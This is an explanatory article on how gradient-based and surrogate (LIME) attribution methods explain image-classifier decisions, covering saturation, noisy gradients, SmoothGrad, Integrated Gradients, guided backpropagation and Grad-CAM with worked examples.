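# Gradient-based and surrogate-model explanations of neural network decisions: how they differ

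## What it means to attribute a decision to parts of the input

Attribution means dividing the credit for a single decision among the parts of the input. An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, such as a photograph, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the decision. Together, the scores form an *attribution map*, which much of the literature calls a saliency map. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture. People want these maps because accuracy on test images does not show what a network relies on. For example, a network that separates wolves from huskies may do so by detecting snow.

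Gradient methods compute a score for each part of the input from the network's derivatives. Surrogate methods, such as LIME, feed the network altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to its outputs. The two can produce quite different scores for the same decision, and it is hard to know which to believe without knowing what each method measures.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives numbers. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so its input is a list of 150,528 numbers. A series of layers transforms that list, and the end of the network produces one number for each category (1,000 of them in this case). That number is the *class score*, or logit. It can be negative and it has no fixed ceiling. To get probabilities,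 a function called the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, and a network with three classes gives it a score of 5 for Pomeranian, 4 for tennis ball and 0 for teapot. The probability of Pomeranian is then 73%. If the tennis-ball score drops to 2, the probability of Pomeranian rises to 95%, even though the Pomeranian score is unchanged.

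*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains class scores rather than probabilities, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of its rivals fall. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, explains the probability instead. Two maps of the same decision may therefore differ simply because they explain different quantities.

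The *derivative* of a class score with respect to one input value is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes and all the others stay fixed. If the derivative of the Pomeranian score with respect to some pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by one unit raises the score by about 0.02. If the derivative is negative, the score falls as the value rises. Backpropagation, which also supplies the derivatives used in training, computes the derivatives for all 150,528 input values in a single backward pass through the layers.

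A deep network's score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, and the derivatives describe only the linear function tangent to it at the image being explained. Simonyan and colleagues therefore present their map as an approximation that holds near the image, but we cannot tell from the derivatives alone how far from the image it holds.

### Three questions behind one heatmap

A bright patch over the Pomeranian's face could mean that small changes to the face would move the score the most, that the score would drop if the face were absent, or only that the dog is there. These meanings answer different questions, which we can call the sensitivity, removal and location questions. Their answers differ often enough that confusing the questions leads to mistakes.

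Derivatives measure how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its input, but people who ask why a network made a decision usually want to know something slightly different. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the rooster score. A sensitivity map may therefore highlight the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish what would make an image more or less a car, which is a matter of sensitivity, from the more basic question of what makes it a car at all.

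The obvious way to test how removing part of an input affects the output is to cover that part and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball".

A one-variable function is enough to show sensitivity and removal coming apart. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so on the sensitivity reading $x$ does not matter. Set $x$ to 0, however, and the output falls from 1 to 0, so on the removal reading $x$ is responsible for everything. (If the score were linear in the pixels,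 the two readings would differ only by a factor: the distance between each pixel's value and the value that replaces it.)

Removal, unlike sensitivity, also requires choosing a replacement value. A network with 150,528 inputs needs 150,528 numbers, and no number stands for a missing input. The *baseline* is the input or fill colour that represents a feature's absence, such as the grey of the sliding square. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that to blame a cause is always to compare, implicitly, the outcome with what would have happened without it. They suggest an all-black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. This is a reasonable default, but it has some odd consequences. For example, a dog's black nose gets no credit, because blacking it out changes nothing.

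Changing only the baseline can change the attribution. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where its value is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), the attribution method they use gives half the credit to each variable. Against the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, since $x_1$ is the same in both inputs and cannot explain the difference in output. Neither attribution is a mistake, because each explains the change from a different baseline. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that an attribution map means little unless those assumptions are reported with it.

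The location question is about the photograph, and one could answer it without a network. People confuse it with the other questions because networks trained to recognise objects often do respond to the objects. Simonyan and colleagues observe that the pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change the least to affect the score the most, and add that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This inference from sensitivity to location works up to a point. They used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method, unlike theirs, was fully supervised. Before drawing the boxes, they had to spread each map over areas of similar colour, because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. A network can also use an object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues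 show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which their map also highlights the leaf, and they note that context may legitimately contribute to a prediction.

Even after choosing one of these questions, some ambiguity remains, since "why husky?" could mean "why husky and not Shih-tzu?" or "why a dog at all?". Fur texture might determine the choice between two breeds but be irrelevant to the choice between dog and cat. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on which of these questions a saliency map is supposed to address, and most existing methods and tests cover only the plain "why husky?".

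### Two families of methods

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods into gradient-based ones and ones that manipulate the image. The practical difference is that gradient-based methods need access to the network's internals, because they run backwards through the layers. The simplest of them is *raw-gradient saliency*, which maps the derivative of a class score with respect to each input value, with no averaging or other change.

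LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on neural networks, decision trees, and commercial systems that show users nothing else. To explain a network's decision about an image, it hides random parts of the image and records the network's output probability for each altered copy. It then fits a *surrogate model*, a simple and usually linear model that imitates the network near that one input and that people interpret in its place. LIME is slower than a gradient map, which takes one backward pass. In 2016, it took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes per image on Google's Inception network.

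The families also usually differ in the unit they score. Raw gradients give a number to every pixel. LIME scores *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour that count as one feature; the yellow-green tennis ball might be a single superpixel. Larger units make a map easier to read but limit what it can show. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain that, because the tint covers the whole image.

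A method's access to the network and the unit it scores are separate choices, though. Grad-CAM uses gradients but produces coarse regions, and anyone can add up pixel scores over a patch. Montavon and colleagues describe researchers who pooled scores into two areas, the box around the object and everything outside it, to measure how much a model relied on context.

A less obvious difference is the *neighbourhood*, the set of altered inputs over which an explanation is meant to describe the network. For a derivative, it contains only images that differ from the original by a vanishingly small amount, while for LIME it includes visibly different images, such as photographs with half their patches greyed out. Both kinds of explanation can be called "local", but the word covers a different range of inputs in each case.

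### Faithful, well placed, or merely convincing

A map can be good in several ways. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the network computes. If a faithful map ranks the Pomeranian's face above the carpet, hiding the face should lower the score more than hiding the carpet. *Localisation* is how well the highlighted area matches a region known or assumed to have caused the decision, as when the brightest pixel falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the dog. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, so a crisp heatmap of two eyes and a muzzle is plausible even if the network relied on something else.

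Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies shows that an explanation can be faithful without localising the right region, if that region is taken to be the animal. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It called an animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. LIME's map for a misclassified husky highlights the snow and misses the dog, which correctly shows what the classifier relied on. The explanations were also useful, since 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before seeing them and 3 did afterwards.

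A blob in the middle of the frame, computed without using the network, does very well on localisation benchmarks whose objects tend to sit near the centre. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) include such a blob among their controls in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They count a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights moves the network's score more than deleting what such a control highlights.

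Explanations that locate the relevant region more accurately need not be more faithful to the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps would stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose brightest pixel fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and the changes in faithfulness were small relative to the spread between test splits, so it is stronger evidence that faithfulness did not clearly improve than that it declined.

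Plausibility is the property most likely to mislead, because it is the one people can judge by looking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's reasoning would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a persuasive but false explanation, which may be worse than no explanation. They also think it is more productive to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than to ask whether it is faithful, since every explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere.

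An attribution map can highlight a feature that the network never learned to use as a clue. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. Five attribution methods, which did not include LIME or Grad-CAM, highlighted the watermark on test images for all three kinds of network, largely regardless of whether the network had learned to use it. Anyone looking at these maps would suspect a shortcut, and for two of the three kinds of network they would be wrong. The watermark may still have influenced those networks' scores without being a learned clue, since the networks trained without it did slightly worse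 when half of the test images carried it.

It is hard to settle which attribution is right because nobody normally knows the true explanation. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound". The raw-gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The Grad-CAM map looks absurd, but nothing in the photograph rules out that the network used the book.

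### A result that looks backwards

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) created test images for which the region that changed the network's decision is known. They used *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly to alter the network's decision while a person still sees the same thing. If the changes stay inside one region of the image, that region flipped the decision, and a good attribution map should highlight it. LIME found the attacked regions better than raw gradients did.

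LIME's advantage over raw gradients is surprising because the attacker altered the pixels by following derivatives. One would expect a map of derivatives to highlight those pixels better than a method that doesn't use derivatives. Göpfert and colleagues credit what they call semantics: LIME and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method that also beat raw gradients) go beyond the raw gradient to larger or higher-level features. That may be right, but LIME also scores patches instead of pixels and removes them instead of changing them slightly. In addition, the test measures localisation (whether a map highlights the right place), not faithfulness. The ranking alone cannot show which of these factors explains LIME's advantage.

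## Raw gradients and averaged gradients

Most later gradient methods reuse the derivatives from raw-gradient saliency. Some multiply them by the pixel values, and others average them over many versions of the image.

### Computing a raw-gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a model that is easy to read. Suppose the class score is linear in the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ lists the pixel values and $w_c$ holds one weight for each. The size of a weight then shows how much that pixel value matters. For a deep network, they use the weights of the tangent linear function at the image $I_0$:

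$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Getting from a photograph to a map takes four steps:

1. Run the network forward on the photograph, keeping the values that each layer produces.
2. Choose a class score. The top class is the usual choice, but the tennis-ball score works equally well and gives a different map of the same photograph.
3. Run backpropagation from that score down to the pixels. Many image networks use the *ReLU*, the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. On the way back, a ReLU lets the derivative through if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise.
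4. Reduce the three derivatives at each pixel (red, green and blue) to one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colours.

The last step can be done in several ways, which give different results. If the derivatives at a pixel are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the largest magnitude is 0.05, the sum of the magnitudes is 0.08, and the plain sum is −0.02.

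Taking magnitudes discards the sign, so a bright pixel on the finished map is one where a tiny change would raise or lower the score a lot. Whether the sign is worth keeping depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. For ordinary photographs they got clearer maps from magnitudes, because an object such as a ball can be darker or lighter than its background, and the sign of the derivative depends on which it is.

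A few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, which can make a map come out almost entirely black. Capping the brightest values at around the 99th percentile prevents this.

### Saturation

The earlier one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, is a case of *saturation*, which means that a feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it don't change the output.

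Saturation is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of 30 random photographs from black up to normal and recorded the GoogleNet classifier's output for the top class. The output flattened out for all 30, and for most of them it did so by 20% of normal brightness. The class scores and the values in the intermediate layers flattened too, so the softmax was not the only cause. The researchers suspect that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well.

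In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, GoogleNet gives a photograph a 0.9938 probability of being a reflex camera, but most of the bright pixels on the gradient map lie to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, and they conclude that the gradient missed the pixels that mattered. The map did not show which pixels would lower the probability if removed. It may still have correctly shown which pixels the probability was most sensitive to, but that is not very useful on a plateau, where all the derivatives are close to zero and software that rescales the map to full brightness highlights whichever are largest.

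Removing features one at a time can also miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output saturates once the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1. When both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 changes nothing because the other is sufficient. A method has to change both inputs at once to show that they matter.

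### Noise

Raw-gradient maps also look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suggest this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. They took a photograph, gradually added a noise pattern too faint to see, and tracked the derivatives at a single pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

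In a ReLU network, two images can have almost the same score and quite different gradient maps. Within a small region of similar images, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the derivatives are constant. Crossing into the next region switches at least one ReLU, which makes the derivatives jump while the score changes continuously.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how quickly gradients at different inputs stop resembling each other as networks get deeper. In a plain ReLU network, the correlation halves with every layer, which leaves about 0.001 after 10 layers. It falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ for $L$ layers, in networks that combine skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) with batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). These results are for fully connected networks with random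 weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so we cannot use the formulas to work out how noisy a trained classifier's gradients are.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose another explanation for the grain in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They attribute it to irrelevant features that get through the ReLUs, and remove it by applying a threshold at each layer during the backward pass. The maps may also be accurate, and the network may really rely on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues left that possibility open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as unsettled.

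### Gradient times input

The cheapest modification is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient times input is exactly what a feature contributes, since a feature with weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score. For a deep network, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. It therefore approximates removing a feature, with zero as the baseline, and takes only one backward pass.

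The estimate assumes that the slope at the image stays constant down to zero, so it fails when the output saturates. In the one-variable example it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, when the true change is 1. Shrikumar and colleagues also report that gradient times input fails on a network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, it misses GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and it finds both patterns.

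Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none. And if the software stores black as 0, the product is 0 at every black pixel, so black objects get no credit.

### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

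If derivatives fluctuate between nearly identical images, an average over such images should be more informative than the value at any one of them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a raw-gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The user chooses the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, and the number of samples, $n$. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10–20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a raw-gradient map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* later used similar settings, with about 50 samples and 5–20% noise.

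The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual because there was no ground truth to compare with. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

If SmoothGrad averages signed derivatives, it has a simple mathematical interpretation. The average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average:

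$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose score for each image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that image. This makes it something of a surrogate method, and it is equivalent to a variant of LIME.

Blurring helps with noisy gradients but does much less for saturation. Suppose $x = 2$ in the one-variable example and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 10% of the range from 0 to 2. Fewer than one sample in a million falls below 1, where the gradient is nonzero, so SmoothGrad still returns 0 in practice.

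The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, making a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range images add their own noise to the map, and puts this added noise's share as high as 12.6%.

### Integrated Gradients: averaging from a baseline to the image

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by also taking derivatives far away from the image, where the output is still changing. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, average the gradient along it, and multiply by the distance that each feature travels:

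$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output that the method explains. With a black baseline, the points on the line are the same photograph at increasing brightness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points, then multiplies the average by $x_i - x'_i$.

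In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

This agreement holds in general. It is called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial F / \partial x_i$, and integrating this rate along the path gives the total difference. Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output, so one can say that a group of pixels accounts for 0.3 of a probability of 0.9. It also makes negative scores meaningful. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions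 and positive scores around their edges, and inferred that the network detects the boundary.

Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. If the scores do not add up to the difference in outputs, the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of that difference, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses 100 steps on a network that detects depression from brain recordings. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model, uses 512 steps for most of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for five of them, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. The computation required is roughly that of one gradient multiplied by the number of steps.

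Passing the check does not make the explanation right, because a curved path from the same baseline also satisfies completeness and can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry, but it may divide the credit differently. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the path. Switching the variables on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

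Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results are a reason to prefer the method only for someone who accepts every axiom in at least one of the sets.

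The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and carries no signal. An output near zero is not enough on its own, because someone could slightly adjust a photograph of a microscope until the network's output for "elephant" is zero. Explanations of elephant photographs against that baseline could then contain traces of the altered image. A black image or an image of pure noise meets both conditions. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and random examples from the training data.

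Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it can reintroduce saturation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines that lie on the path, and proves that this equals a single integral that gives more weight to gradients closer to the input, which are often saturated. With baselines spread evenly along the path, the score in the one-variable example falls from 1 to 0.25, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness with respect to the original baseline.

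Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, point out that saturation is also a problem for ordinary Integrated Gradients. If the output rises early on the path and then levels off, the useful gradients come from a short stretch and the remaining steps add mostly noise. They replace the straight line with a path towards an input for which the network gives every class the same probability. The new path improved one of their evaluation measures most clearly and was only competitive on the others.

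### Changing the gradients without changing the decisions

All these methods assume that the derivatives of a class score reveal something about the network's decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this need not be true.

Take the earlier scores of 5 for Pomeranian, 4 for tennis ball and 0 for teapot. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities alone, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The added amount can also vary from image to image. It can be any function $g(x)$, provided every class receives the same amount:

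$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}, \qquad \nabla\big(S_c + g\big) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the probabilities, but $\nabla g$ stays in the gradient of each class score. If $g$ is a large multiple of the brightness of the top-left corner, the altered network makes the same decisions as the original on every image, but its raw-gradient maps highlight that corner for every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this kind of alteration on VGG19, a standard image classifier. Heatmaps based on the altered class scores kept highlighting the upper left corner, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

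The same problem affects gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients whenever they explain class scores. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to probabilities, which the alteration does not change. The problem could also arise without deliberate tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks whose outputs match around an image but whose class-score gradients differ greatly.

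An obvious fix is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels. But when the network is very confident, $P_c$ is close to 1 and the two terms on the right nearly cancel too, leaving a small gradient that noise can easily obscure. Another fix is to explain how far a class score exceeds the average of all the scores, which removes $g$ without this side effect. Shrikumar and colleagues had done much the same in 2016 by subtracting the average over the classes from each final-layer weight.

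If class-score gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they so often concentrate on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then show which changes make a photograph more typical of its class, which is different from showing what separates that class from the others.

To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, pushing one version to model the images better and another to model them worse. They then deleted the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how well accuracy held up. Accuracy held up well with maps from the better image model and worst with maps from the worse one. The better model's maps even beat the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels the ordinary network didn't need.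 This is hard to explain if a gradient map only records how one particular network decides.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients for interpretation at all, which seems to go further than their argument supports. They prove that networks with misleading gradients exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Still, a class-score map alone is not enough to rule out the problem, so it makes sense to compare it with one that $g$ cannot affect.

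### Is the noise part of the network?

Averaging gradients produces cleaner maps, but it also discards information if the graininess of the raw map reflects something the network computes. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to measure both sides of this trade-off on one scale.

One measure of a map's complexity is its *expected frequency*, which is high when values alternate rapidly between neighbouring pixels and low when the map consists of smooth blobs. One measure of a method's unfaithfulness is the *explanation gap*, which in theory is the squared difference between the network's gradient and the gradient of the smoother function that the method implicitly explains. That function is rarely available, so the practical version is the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the method's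 map and the raw-gradient map. Raw gradients have a gap of zero by definition.

They also changed the network by replacing the ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$. This function approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The table compares a small ReLU network with a rounded one ($\beta = 0.9$), both trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are averages over 1,000 images, scaled by 10,000.

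| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Rounded: expected frequency | Rounded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Smoothing the corners of the ReLUs nearly halved the complexity of the raw-gradient map, making it smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network. This left almost no noise for SmoothGrad to remove. Much of the apparent noise therefore comes from the network's sharp corners. Adversarial training also gives cleaner gradients. Integrated Gradients left the noise almost unchanged, as one might expect of a method designed to address saturation.

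When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks to completion, the smoother ones, with rounded activations, reached lower accuracy. For the main comparison, they stopped training once a network reached 60% validation accuracy, so the table describes fairly weak classifiers. Averaging had a much smaller effect in networks already trained on the full ImageNet. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for ResNet-50, a network with skip connections, and 0.001 for a vision transformer. In the transformers they trained themselves, the version with ReLUs had slightly smoother gradients than one with a rounded alternative, contrary to their theory.

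The explanation gap is also a narrow measure of faithfulness. Two maps can have the same expected frequency and highlight different objects, so the small gap for Integrated Gradients does not mean that its maps resemble raw gradients. More importantly, the measure treats the raw gradient as perfectly faithful, even when the derivative is 0 at $x = 2$ or the map highlights the top-left corner because someone added $g$ to every score. The study gives good evidence that SmoothGrad removes real features of the network's gradient, but it does not show that those features mattered to the decision.

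## Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM each need only one backward pass, and they produce cleaner maps than raw gradients because they don't use the true gradient at the pixels. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient at every ReLU during the backward pass, while Grad-CAM stops the pass at an inner layer.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which tested whether image networks need max-pooling, a step that shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small window. To see what their network had learned without max-pooling, they started from Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, which runs a network's operations in reverse, from the activation of one unit down to the pixels. The deconvnet did not produce sharp images for the higher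 layers, because without max-pooling its output does not depend on a particular photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that a deconvnet does nearly the same thing as backpropagation and differs only at the ReLUs. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the way back. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the ReLU passes down:

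$$\text{gradient: } \mathbf{1}[z>0]\,R \qquad \text{deconvnet: } \mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbf{1}[z>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$$

Suppose one pixel feeds three units, each with a weight of 1.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Total at the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, $z$ | 2 | 3 | −1 | |
| Signal from above, $R$ | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Gradient passes | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
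| Deconvnet passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unit C is inactive, so it correctly contributes nothing to the gradient. Unit B is active and lowers the class score, but guided backpropagation discards its negative gradient. The guided map therefore gives this pixel a positive value, even though brightening it slightly would lower the class score.

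This happens at every layer, so guided backpropagation also loses double negatives. If a unit supports the class by suppressing another unit that counts against the class, the signal becomes zero before it reaches the supporting unit. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an "imputed" gradient, not a true one.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) runs the backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer. That layer's output is a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps a muzzle or a patch of yellow fuzz, is detected at each position. In VGG-16, a standard 16-layer classifier, each grid is 14 by 14 cells.

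Each channel $A^k$ gets a weight for class $c$, which is the derivative of the class score $S_c$ averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

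Suppose the muzzle channel has a weight of 0.6 for the Pomeranian class and the yellow-fuzz channel has a weight of −0.3. The activations are 2 and 0 over the dog's face, so the weighted sum there is 1.2. They are 0 and 3 over the ball, so the sum there is −0.9, which becomes 0. If the weights for the tennis-ball class are −0.2 and 0.7, the same activations give 0 over the face and 2.1 over the ball. The channels are the same for both classes, so only the weights make the map class-specific.

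The map is coarse because it has only 196 cells, each covering a 16-by-16-pixel patch of the photograph, and interpolation smooths the cells without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues still use the last convolutional layer because it responds to complex patterns such as object parts and retains information about position, which is lost in the fully connected layers after it. They got worse localisation from earlier layers.

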